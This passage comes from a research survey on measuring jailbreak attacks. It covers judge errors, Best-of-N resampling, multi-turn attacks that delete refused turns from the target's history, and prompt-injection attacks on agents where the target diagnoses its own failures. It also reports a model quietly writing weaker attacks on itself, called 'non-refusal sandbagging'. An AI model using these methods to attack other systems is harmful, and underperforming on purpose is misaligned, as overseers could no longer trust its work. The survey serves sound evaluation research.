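Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found a similar excess of false successes using human labels. People checked 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the two groups, but its description of the scores supports this reading.) In one comparison of attacks, a method that sends thousands of randomly altered prompts had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterward.

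False successes can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Franco's searches stopped when the scorer reported a success, so about 1,800 of the PAIR runs against Opus 4.8 ended on a false success, possibly with most of their budget unused. TAP's collapse under a weak judge in 2023 was a more extreme case. The panel could discard the false successes, but it could not restart the searches or recover real successes that the scorer had missed, so the confirmed rates are probably too low for these attacks and budgets.

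The number of judges who must agree matters almost as much as using a panel at all. The next table pools results from tree search and persuasion, the two attacks run against all three models.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
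| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 resists best under every voting rule, but the ranking of the other two models depends on the rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0% of the flagged replies, while the other four judges confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. A four-vote rule therefore often requires all four of the other judges to agree, and a five-vote rule depends largely on Gemini's vote.

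Judges can agree and still be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found some kinds of request on which their judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. But those judges were older safety classifiers, much weaker than the models on Franco's panel, and they judged only replies that another judge had already flagged, which probably made the cases harder than usual.

Replies that open with a refusal or a warning and then supply harmful content are especially easy to misjudge. Franco read a small sample of confirmed jailbreaks against Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth were of this kind. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the problem by adding a refusal sentence before harmful text and leaving the rest unchanged. Three small chat models acting as judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while a classifier trained for the task reversed only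 0.4%. The added sentence also misled a human annotator in two of 80 cases, so a person who reads only the opening of a reply will make the same mistake.

### Half of the successes came at the first step

Just over half of TAP's successes came at the first level of the tree, 247 of 477 (52%) against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 (54%) against Fable 5.1. Franco infers from this that one or two refinements are usually enough.

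At the first level, though, the attacker probably had no reply to learn from. The algorithm that Mehrotra and colleagues published starts with an empty history, so the attacker writes its first prompts from the harmful request alone. If Franco's TAP runs followed that algorithm, reflection on replies cannot explain the first-level successes. Chain of thought might still explain them, since TAP's original instructions have the attacker write a note before every prompt, including the first.

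The later successes came after the target model had replied to earlier prompts, so that feedback may have produced them. The extra attempts may have produced them instead, since each search could send three prompts at the first level and up to 21 at the next two.

The step counts do not match the main results. They add up to 477 successes against Fable 5, where the panel confirmed 393, and 670 against Fable 5.1, where it confirmed 685. They also differ from the scorer's totals of about 656 and 730. The step counts may come from an earlier panel of three judges that Franco later replaced. If the 477 include all 393 confirmed successes against Fable 5, the first level accounts for between 41% and 63% of those 393, so "about half" is a fair but imprecise summary.

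### When the model does not answer

Many attempts drew no text at all. In the tests of tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. An empty reply can never count as a jailbreak, so Franco recalculated the rates for answered attempts alone:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
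| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 nearly disappears under tree search, while the three models remain far apart under persuasion. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how they respond to a persuasive framing, and that Fable 5 looked better under tree search mostly because it so often gave no response.

This goes a little too far, because the recalculation removes different prompts for each model. If Fable 5 stayed silent on the most dangerous requests, the rest were milder, and 9.7% does not show how it would have done had it answered everything. Silence also protects people, so the original rates are the better guide to how much harmful text an attacker can obtain. The answered-only rates are more useful for estimating what might happen if a developer made the model less evasive.

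Some of the empty replies may have come from safety classifiers rather than from the model itself. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and set them to block more borderline requests than it did for earlier models. Franco did not set out to test such filters, but the hosted service may have applied them anyway. The cybersecurity results would fit this explanation, since the pooled success rate was 9.24% against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. However, only about a tenth of the requests concern cybersecurity, so these classifiers cannot explain most of the empty replies.

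### Did Fable 5.1 get worse?

Franco claims that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5, the model it replaced, but acknowledges a serious flaw in the comparison, which is that the attacker also changed. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model attacked Fable 5.1 some months later. The scorer in the tree search changed too, from a separate model to the attacker itself. The new scorer rarely reported false successes, so it cut fewer searches short. If every search that stopped on a false success against Fable 5 had eventually found a real one, the attack success rate would have been 8.4%, close to the 8.75% against Fable 5.1.

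A stronger attacker might help most under persuasion, the only kind of attack where Fable 5.1 did much worse, because a single persuasive message, unlike a search, can't make up for weak writing with more tries. This weakens Franco's argument that a stronger attacker should help about equally in every kind of attack. Franco's better argument is that a stronger attacker would not make a target safer, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This suggests that the model itself changed, though it does not show how much that change contributed to the higher success rate under persuasion. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle that question.

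Anthropic's own tests give the claim some independent support. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1, a model closely related to Fable 5.1, responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its public chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and it reports the same effect in the Opus 5 system card. Franco attacked the models through a programming interface and did not reproduce these instructions, output filters or monitoring, so the same attacks would probably succeed less often against the public service.

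System cards report results for adaptive attackers, but the figures for Fable 5 cover prompt injection rather than harmful requests from a user. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarized the Fable 5 card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injection attacks on coding tasks, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk these rates imply depends heavily on whether they count attempts or scenarios. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, 200 attempts would break 56% of scenarios at least once for Fable 5 and 99% for Opus 4.8.

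Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a commentary on the later system card, reports that resistance to instructions planted in content such as web pages (indirect prompt injection) then improved again, while safety on single-turn requests became slightly worse.

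### What a red-team report has to state

A success rate means little unless readers know how many replies each goal allowed and whether one success among them was enough. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack could use the best of 392 replies while the older one got only one. A report should therefore give the success rate for a single try as well as for the whole budget. If the attack learns from replies, the report should also give the number of successes at each step and say whether the first step came before any reply. It should also describe the attacker's model, instructions and access, since changing any of them changes what the rate measures.

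The judge needs its own error rates, measured against human labels separately for each target and each attack. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets have the same true success rate of 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. It nevertheless reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. That removes the false successes but does not restore the missed ones. Dividing by recall, the share of real successes that the judge catches, corrects for both:

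$$\alpha = \text{ASR} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

The judge's precision has to be measured in the same experiment, because precision falls when real successes are rare. Human checkers should read whole replies, including some that the judge marked as failures, because recall can't be estimated without them.

A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker asked for. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a well-known jailbreak study and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Even when all the requests are harmful, an average success rate can hide large differences. Franco's tree search and persuasion attacks, pooled, succeeded on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation against Fable 5.1 and on 26.7% of those about phishing and ransomware against Opus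 4.8. The same ransomware attacks never worked against Fable 5.1. The 55 subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests each, so a different mix could change the overall rate and even the models' ranking.

Finally, a report has to include how serious the successes were. Oathout and colleagues score the request before reading the reply, then score how much closer the reply brings the user to causing harm. Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Its example is a jailbreak that gets a model to discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. An attack success rate would count this as one success whenever it happened, but on Anthropic's scale it would have been a serious finding in December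 2021, when the flaw was new, and would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

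## Whether analysing the reply beats simply trying again (2025–2026)

An attacker that reads a refusal and writes a new message learns something about what went wrong and also gets another try. Most comparisons of attacks change both at once. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) as arguing that repeated sampling may largely explain the apparent advantage of multi-turn attacks.

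A ten-turn conversation gives the attacker at least ten chances, compared with one for a single prompt, so it could succeed more often even if reading the replies didn't help. Single-prompt refinement has the same problem, since about half of the tree search's successes against recent Claude models probably came before the attacker had seen any reply.

### What extra tries can do by themselves

The value of extra tries depends on how the chance of success varies across requests, which the overall single-try success rate doesn't show. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of single tries. If every request has the same 5% chance, twenty independent tries will succeed at least once on about 64% of requests ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). If instead one request in twenty always succeeds and the others never do, the attack will succeed on 5% of requests no matter how many times it is tried.

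Let $\theta$ be the chance that one try succeeds on a given request. Over a whole set of requests, the success rate after $N$ independent tries is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-\theta)^N\right].$$

For a given average $\theta$, the success rate from resampling is highest when all requests are equally hard and lowest when each one always succeeds or always fails. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time on its first try must therefore end up between 5% and 64% after twenty tries if it only resamples. A reflective attacker that went from 5% to 80% in twenty tries would have to be doing more than resampling. If it reached 40%, nobody could tell whether it was doing more without running the resampler on the same requests.

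Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They assume that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests that still resist after many tries is then approximately

$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

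where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a given average, a small $\alpha$ means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra tries help slowly. For example, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3.8$ give an average of 5% on a single try. The success rate is then about 32% after twenty tries and 49% after a hundred. If every request had a 5% chance, a hundred tries would give over 99%.

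Feng and colleagues fitted this model to 100 tries on each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points. The usual shortcut, which treats a request as hopeless if none of the first 100 tries succeeded, was off by 12.0 points. They also found that one attack did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so which attack is stronger can depend on the number of tries.

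How successes are spread across requests matters as much when comparing defences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested 100 requests with 100 tries each against Gemma 2 9B. Having the model check each request before answering stopped 99.8% of tries, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet the self-check failed at least once on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. About 440 tries got past the classifier, but they were concentrated on a few requests, while the 20 or so that got past the self-check were scattered over many.

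### Best-of-N: many tries and no feedback

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), describes one of the simplest attacks that rely only on retrying. A program makes random changes to the letters and capitalisation of a harmful request, sends the result, and has a judge grade the reply. It repeats this with new random changes until a reply counts as a success or it has made $N$ tries. The attack uses no attacker model, and no reply affects a later prompt.

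With 10,000 tries per request, this method succeeded on 89% of the 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues checked all the flagged replies by hand, so false successes cannot explain these rates. With 100 tries, the rates were 50% and 41%, respectively, while sending each request once, unaltered, succeeded on 0.6% against Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, but the result sets a demanding baseline. An attacker that reasons about each refusal has to do better than one with no understanding, given the same number of queries.

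Randomly changing the prompt works much better than sending the same words again. Over 500 tries, altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as unaltered ones, depending on the target. Success was still partly luck, since prompts that had succeeded once worked only 15% to 46% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again.

A fair resampling baseline therefore needs tries that actually differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues learned this by mistakenly sending a fixed prompt to a target with its randomness switched off, so their hundred tries amounted to one. They now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, because a weak baseline can make feedback look more useful than it is.

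Some requests are much harder than others, and largely the same requests are hard for different models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries each needed, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. Real attacks therefore lie between the two extremes in the arithmetic. Hughes and colleagues also reported that success grows with $N$ roughly as a power law, which let them forecast the success rate at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a power law this closely.

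Feedback and resampling can also work together. Hughes and colleagues adapted PAIR to write a single prefix that would work for many requests, with GPT-4o revising it based on earlier attempts. Adding the prefix to Best-of-N raised the final success rate against GPT-4o from 86% to 97%. On Claude models, however, the search found no useful text prefix, although random changes alone had succeeded on most requests.

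### Multi-turn attacks on equal budgets

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much existing multi-turn attacks depend on extra tries. They rebuilt five attacks and ran each with two budgets. The larger budget allowed up to 50 messages, with the retries and restarts each attack normally uses. The smaller one allowed ten messages and no restarts.

Against GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% with the generous budget to 45.9% with the tight one. The rate for X-Teaming, the system of several prompted models, fell from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's rate hardly changed, at 24.1% and 24.8%. Extra search therefore accounts for a large part of some attacks' success and almost none of Crescendo's. Requiring three judges to agree lowered the rates further, and no attack with the tight budget then exceeded 25.2% against GPT-5.

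Zhang, Wei and colleagues then swapped parts between attacks. How an attack wrote its messages made the largest difference, and how it repaired refused messages made a moderate one. The two best writing methods, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, compose each message after reading the conversation, while the other three plan their messages in advance. The replies may therefore be useful mainly for deciding what to write next, and less for fixing what failed.

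X-Teaming prepares a pool of different strategies, whereas Crescendo uses one. With the other parts held the same, repeated random runs of Crescendo's strategy eventually did about as well as working through X-Teaming's pool, so planned variety was not essential either. This partly supports the resampling argument, although each Crescendo conversation still responded to the target's replies.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, compare a blind attacker with one that reads replies, on much newer targets. The blind attacker, SEMA, writes a seven-message plan before the conversation begins. SEMA-Auto reads each reply, writes the next message and decides when to stop, up to a limit of ten. Feng and colleagues trained both attackers separately against each target. The table gives success rates on HarmBench for one conversation and for the best of ten.

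| Target | Blind, one conversation | Reads replies, one conversation | Blind, ten conversations | Reads replies, ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 61.6% | 80.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 53.5% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.1% | 66.0% | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26.4% | 38.4% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

The attacker that reads replies beats the blind one by 12 to 19 points with one conversation and by 3 to 11 points with ten. Ten blind conversations beat one adaptive conversation against every target, so nine more tries helped more than reading the replies. If every request had a 26.4% chance of success in each conversation with GPT-6 Astra, ten blind conversations would have succeeded on about 95% of requests, but they succeeded on only 67.9%.

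The lead does not isolate the effect of feedback, because SEMA-Auto and SEMA were also trained differently. TRACE, another trained attacker that reads replies, succeeded on 3.8% of requests against GPT-6 Astra, far below the blind plan's rate. Reading the replies helps little if the attacker has not learned to attack the target.

The rule for counting success can also add hidden tries. In Feng and colleagues' tests on five other targets, GOAT succeeded on an average of 17.6% of requests when only the last reply counted, and 63.0% when any of the first ten replies could count. Some of these conversations, however, may have really succeeded before ending in a refusal.

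Conversations can have a higher average success rate than single messages largely because of one technique. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark on payments by AI agents, reports 130 successful attacks in conversations and 10 in single messages on its middle levels, from similar numbers of attempts. One technique, which relies on forged receipts, produced 112 of the 130 and one of the 10. The other techniques together succeeded 18 times in about 34,000 conversations and 9 times in about 36,000 single messages.

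Training can also make a conversation less necessary. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a trained attacker tried to get another agent to misuse its tools on very hard tasks. Its success rate peaked at 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three. The single-message attacker's prompts settled at about 70 tokens, although it had room for much longer ones.

### Forgetting failures on one side only

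*Reject, Remember, Retry* comes closer to separating the effect of knowing about past failures from the effect of extra tries. In most multi-turn attacks, the attacker and the target share the same history. GOAT leaves refusals in that history, while Crescendo deletes them for both sides. Novikova and colleagues use what they call asymmetric memory, deleting a failed turn from the target's history but keeping the reason for the failure in the attacker's.

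The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker reads a short summary of the attack so far and writes a message.
2. The target replies, using the conversation that it still has.
3. A judge gives the reply a risk score from 0 to 100, says whether the attack has succeeded, and briefly explains its decision.
4. If the score does not beat the best so far, the program removes the message and reply from the target's conversation. After ten such rejections, it keeps every turn.
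5. Another model updates the attacker's summary, including after a rejected turn. The summary records what the attacker tried, why it failed and what might still work.

In symbols, let $H_k$ be the conversation that the target sees after attempt $k$, $s_k$ the attacker's summary, and $e_k$ the judge's evaluation. Then

$$r_k = T(H_{k-1}, x_k), \qquad s_k = U(s_{k-1}, x_k, r_k, e_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = P(g, s_k).$$

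If the program rejects the turn, $H_k = H_{k-1}$. Otherwise, $H_k$ also includes $x_k$ and $r_k$. The summary changes in both cases.

This gives a multi-turn attack an advantage that PAIR has automatically. Attackers can delete turns because APIs usually let the user send, and therefore edit, the whole conversation with each request, unless the provider keeps its own record of refusals.

Novikova and colleagues tested four versions of the attack. Each run could send the target at most 20 messages, counting those the program later removed. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of five runs succeeded.

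| Version | Success within five runs | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Full conversation and explanations of failures, instead of the summary | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Rejection, but no memory of rejected turns | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| Summary, but no rejection | 35.6% | 6,201 |

### What the four versions show

The most useful comparison is between the version that scored 48.3% and the one that scored 36.1%. Both removed failed turns from the conversation and allowed the same number of messages, but only the first gave the attacker the judge's explanation of each rejected attempt. In the second, the attacker saw the same conversation as before the failure and had to write another message, which is close to resampling. The 12-point gap is therefore good evidence that knowing about past failures can help beyond the extra tries.

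The compact summary added less than three points to this and used fewer tokens. A list of explanations did almost as well, so most of the benefit apparently came from the information itself, and little from how the summary organised it.

Memory was not enough by itself, however. When refusals stayed in the target's conversation, the success rate was only 35.6%, even though the attacker still had its summary. Novikova and colleagues attribute most of the gain to remembering rejected turns, yet removing either rejection or memory lowered the success rate by about 15 points. The two seem to work only in combination, but no version lacked both, so the results do not show whether either one helps alone.

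The experiment also does not test chain of thought. The full method instructs the attacker to write only the next message and uses separate model calls to produce the explanations and the summary. The four versions differ in what information the attacker receives and what is removed from the target's context, but not in whether the attacker reasons before it writes. No version told the attacker only that an attempt had been rejected, without a reason, as Zhou and colleagues did in one of their tests on agents.

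The size of the effect is uncertain. The percentages average two small experiments, one with 15 tasks against Llama 3 8B and one with 90 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o. Each experiment counts equally, so a single task in the smaller one moves the average by 3.3 points, more than the difference between the summary and the explanations. Novikova and colleagues report a 20-point difference between versions with the same retry budget, but the averaged results show about 15.

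The no-memory version may also be poor at resampling. Its attacker used a temperature of 0.5, a fairly low setting for randomness, and Novikova and colleagues suspect that it kept writing similar messages. Zhang, Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 1.2 when they found that random variety could match planned variety. A more varied attacker might have closed part of the 12-point gap without any memory. Novikova and colleagues did not compare their method with Best-of-N on an equal budget, and list this as future work.

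They draw another argument against the resampling explanation from their comparison with GOAT, Crescendo and a third attack, ActorAttack. On HarmBench, one run of their method succeeded on 24.4% of requests against GPT-4o. The best of the other attacks reached 15.6% in five runs, with five times the budget. The same pattern holds for three of the six targets in their table, though they give the number as four in their discussion.

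This is limited evidence because Novikova and colleagues' versions of the rival attacks seem to have been weak. Their Crescendo succeeded on only 6.7% of requests against GPT-4o in five runs with the larger of the two attacker models. In *MT-JailBench*, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% in one attack of at most ten messages, even though three judges had to agree. The studies used different attackers, judges and selections of requests, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Novikova and colleagues' four-way test is more convincing because the versions it compares share most of their parts.

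All six targets date from 2024, and the same judge guided the attacks and determined which had succeeded. The four-way test therefore gives evidence of how a multi-turn attack can benefit from feedback, but it may not predict how much feedback would help against current models.

### Does a higher score mean the attack is getting closer?

The rejection rule assumes that a reply with a higher risk score is closer to success. Novikova and colleagues checked this against what happened later in each conversation. On HarmBench, conversations that had left the bottom fifth of the scale were two to five times as likely to succeed later. Further increases in the score added little to that likelihood.

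They also measured how often the score ranked a turn that led to a later success above one that did not. It did so 59% to 70% of the time on HarmBench, but only about half the time, as expected by chance, on the 15 other tasks. The score could show that the target had started to engage with the request, but not how much work remained.

Conversations that reached a score of 80 or more without succeeding were less likely to succeed later (8.7%) than those whose best score was between 40 and 60 (18.8%). The rule may be partly responsible. Once a reply scores 95, the next has to score higher to stay in the conversation, so the program may discard useful steps. Novikova and colleagues suggest rejecting a turn only if its score falls back to the lowest range, or resetting the record after a very high score. They have not tested either change.

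The program rejected about half of all messages, and it kept the next turn after only 15% to 21% of rejections. Most conversations longer than one turn reached the limit of ten rejections. This looks more like repeated sampling with a coarse filter and a memory than steady progress. It also fits the earlier finding that TAP did as well with a yes-or-no verdict as with scores from 1 to 10.

A more detailed score might be a better guide. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use a judge that estimates separately whether a reply engages with the request, how specific it is and how complete it is. The overall score is

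$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \times S,$$

where $P_{\text{engage}}$ is the probability that the reply engages and $S$ is its specificity from 0 to 1. If the reply engages and the score has improved, the attacker works on specificity or completeness, whichever is lower. Otherwise, it changes strategy. This makes use of the distinction that a single risk score blurs.

With ten queries per request, the method succeeded on 84.4% of 100 requests, averaged across five small open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the method succeeded on 19%, TAP on 15% and PAIR on 2%.

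But these comparisons have the same resampling problem. The method runs six searches at once and starts them with a range of strategies. If the searches take turns, six of the ten queries are opening attempts, and at most four can use feedback from earlier in the same search. Some of the lead may therefore come from more varied openings. Running the same six searches with a yes-or-no verdict instead of the detailed score would better test whether the score helps.

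Judging whether an attack has succeeded is also a different skill from carrying one out. SEMA-Auto has to decide when to stop, and Feng and colleagues varied how strongly its training rewarded correct decisions. Its accuracy on a balanced test rose from 60%, not far above chance, to 92%. The attack success rate also improved, but it depended much less on the strength of this reward.

A written memory can also lead an attacker away from its original goal. In some of Novikova and colleagues' failed attacks, the attacker kept steering towards safer subjects, and the summary recorded each one as a promising direction. The summary kept the latest progress but gradually lost the goal, even though the attacker's instructions still stated it. The researchers suggest tying the summary to the task, for example by having it record how far the conversation has moved from the goal.

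## Who should diagnose a failed attempt, and from what evidence (2026)

An attacker usually has to infer why a target refused from its reply, perhaps with a judge's comment or a list of the agent's actions. Kang and colleagues tested whether the target could explain the failure better, since its own session produced the decision. They separated diagnosis from proposal and varied which session did each.

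### Three ways to divide the work

Their tasks come from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with working imitations of more than 50 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. After each attempt, a program inspects the simulated application and counts the attack as successful only if the harm took place, for example if private data reached the attacker's account. This matters because some agents carry out a harmful action and then refuse, which a judge reading only the last message could mistake for safe behaviour.

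Kang and colleagues attacked three agents on tasks in telecoms, office workflow, customer relationship management and coding. The agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's agent framework, GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw. In each case, the same model played every role, so differences between arrangements reflect how the work was divided, not the ability of the models. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

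| Diagnosis by | Proposal by | Direct misuse | Prompt injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The top row is Chen and colleagues' method, in which an outside critic reads the attack and a record of the agent's actions, then comments on the failure. In the other two rows, the target's session stays open after a failure, and the target explains where and why the attack stopped working. In the middle row, the attacker receives only this explanation.

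Letting the target diagnose the failed attempt added 5.9 points overall, and more for prompt injection than for direct misuse. Kang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the many ways an injection can fail. The agent may never have opened the file with the planted text, a tool may have returned an error, or the agent may have read the text and dismissed it. The final reply can look the same in all three cases, although each needs a different revision.

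### What a transcript leaves out

Let $L_k$ be the target's complete session after attempt $k$, and let $\phi(L_k)$ be the part of it that the test program passes to an outside critic. The two kinds of diagnosis are then

$$c_k = C(\phi(L_k)) \quad \text{(outside critic)}, \qquad c_k = T(L_k) \quad \text{(target)}.$$

These formulas differ in both the reader and the evidence. Kang and colleagues did not test an outside critic with the complete session, $C(L_k)$, which would be needed to separate the two effects. If that critic did as well as the target, red teams would need better logs rather than the target's help.

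They varied the evidence but kept the target as the critic. In one version, they removed only the target's reasoning from its session history before asking it to diagnose the failed attempt. A separate attacker wrote the next attempt in both versions.

| Target | Attack | Reasoning removed | Full session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompt injection | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct misuse | 25% | 42% |
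| GPT-5.1 | Prompt injection | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct misuse | 65% | 71% |

Removing the reasoning lowered scores by 6 to 17 points. This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the same model wrote the diagnosis each time and only the information it was given differed. The size of the effect is less certain, because results with the full session varied between experiments. GPT-5.1 in the same framework scored 82% on injection and 71% on direct misuse in this experiment, but 66.1% and 85.5% in the main comparison. The two experiments probably used different tasks or settings, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

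A real adversary would often lack this evidence. Developers tend to hide a model's raw reasoning, and someone who plants text in a web page cannot question the agent that later reads it. The adversary could question their own copy of the agent, but might not have its instructions or its reasoning. Diagnosis by the target is therefore mainly useful to developers, and success rates obtained with it may overstate what an outsider could do.

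Kang and colleagues also judged a diagnosis only by whether later attacks succeeded, so a mistaken diagnosis could score well, just as it can earn a reward when an attacker is being trained.

### Why the target writes weak attacks on itself

The two lower rows of the main table use the same kind of diagnosis, and only the proposer differs. Success fell by 17 points when the target had to turn its own diagnosis into the next attack. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, criticism and revision both served a harmless purpose. Here, the target may readily explain a failure but resist using the explanation in another attack. Its session contains the harmful goal, its own safety rules and an account of how the attack failed. Together, these make the purpose of the next step obvious.

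Refusals explain part of the drop. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when the target proposed, and the share of individual steps from 10.1% to 33.0%. The averages conceal three quite different patterns:

- GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw went from almost no refusals to 84.0%, and its success rate on direct misuse fell from 86.2% to 56.7%.
- GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework refused on only 3.6% of tasks, yet success fell from 85.5% to 60.6% on direct misuse and by 22 points on prompt injection.
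- Gemini 3.1 Pro refused on 71% to 80% of tasks in all three arrangements, and success fell by only 5.4 and 1.7 points.

The refusal rate is hard to interpret because Kang and colleagues do not give their criteria for detecting refusals. In OpenClaw, at least a quarter of the tasks must have involved both a refusal and a successful attack, since the refusal and attack success rates add up to well over 100%. A recorded refusal therefore does not mean that the whole run failed.

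In OpenAI's framework, GPT-5.1 usually agreed to write the next attack, but the attacks were worse. Kang and colleagues call this "non-refusal sandbagging". *Sandbagging* usually means underperforming on purpose, but they use the word without making any claim about motive. The model may also write poorly because its session is full of material from the original task, or because it stays too close to the approach that just failed. Having the target's session revise an equally difficult but harmless prompt would help to distinguish these explanations. If the harmless revisions were just as weak, the harmful purpose would not be the cause.

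Training can also overcome a model's reluctance, as it did in Wang and colleagues' self-play. Kang and colleagues' result is for models without such training.

### How firm the comparison is

Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on a selected subset of the tasks and report that the same ordering held, but only first place stayed the same.

| GPT-5.5 agent | Attack | Both steps separate | Target diagnoses only | Target does both |
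|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct misuse | 56.0% | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Prompt injection | 37.8% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw | Direct misuse | 57.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| OpenClaw | Prompt injection | 41.3% | 52.6% | 42.0% |

In three of the four settings, having the target do everything worked better than having it do nothing. The drawback of letting the target propose was also much smaller than before, at 2.4 to 10.6 points. The benefit of having the target diagnose thus carried over to a newer model better than the drawback of having it propose.

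The paper does not report the number of tasks, the number of attempts per task, the number of runs, or any measure of uncertainty. An appendix lists most of these as details to include in the final version. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a gain of 5.9 points is larger than chance variation.

Some of the totals also disagree with the breakdowns. For direct misuse, diagnosis by the target added 1.0, 9.8 and 5.7 points for the three agents. Any fixed weighting of the agents that reproduces the starting rate of 73.1% would give an overall gain of at least 4.8 points, but the paper reports 2.9. In customer relationship management, the paper reports gains of 8.5 points for direct misuse and 6.6 for injection, but a simple average over the published risk categories falls from 54.2% to 52.6% for direct misuse and stays at 66.6% for injection. The categories differ in size, but probably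 not by enough to explain the discrepancy. For office workflow, which had the largest reported gain, the category table repeats the telecoms figures.

The direction of the main result is still plausible, since the GPT-5.5 comparison and the reasoning test both support it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the success rates do not apply to agents in general. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from attacks that had already succeeded against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, within ten rounds of revision. GPT-5.1 was also the target in two of Kang and colleagues' three main set-ups, so many of the tasks may have been ones it was already known to fail.

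### A judge that supplies the diagnosis

The critic can also be the judge. Tan and colleagues' judge rates several aspects of each reply and sorts it into one of seven categories, such as refusal, compliance and answering a harmless version of the question. A program reduces these results to a score from 1 to 10 and a sentence about the main weakness. The attacker receives both, along with an instruction about which strategy to use next.

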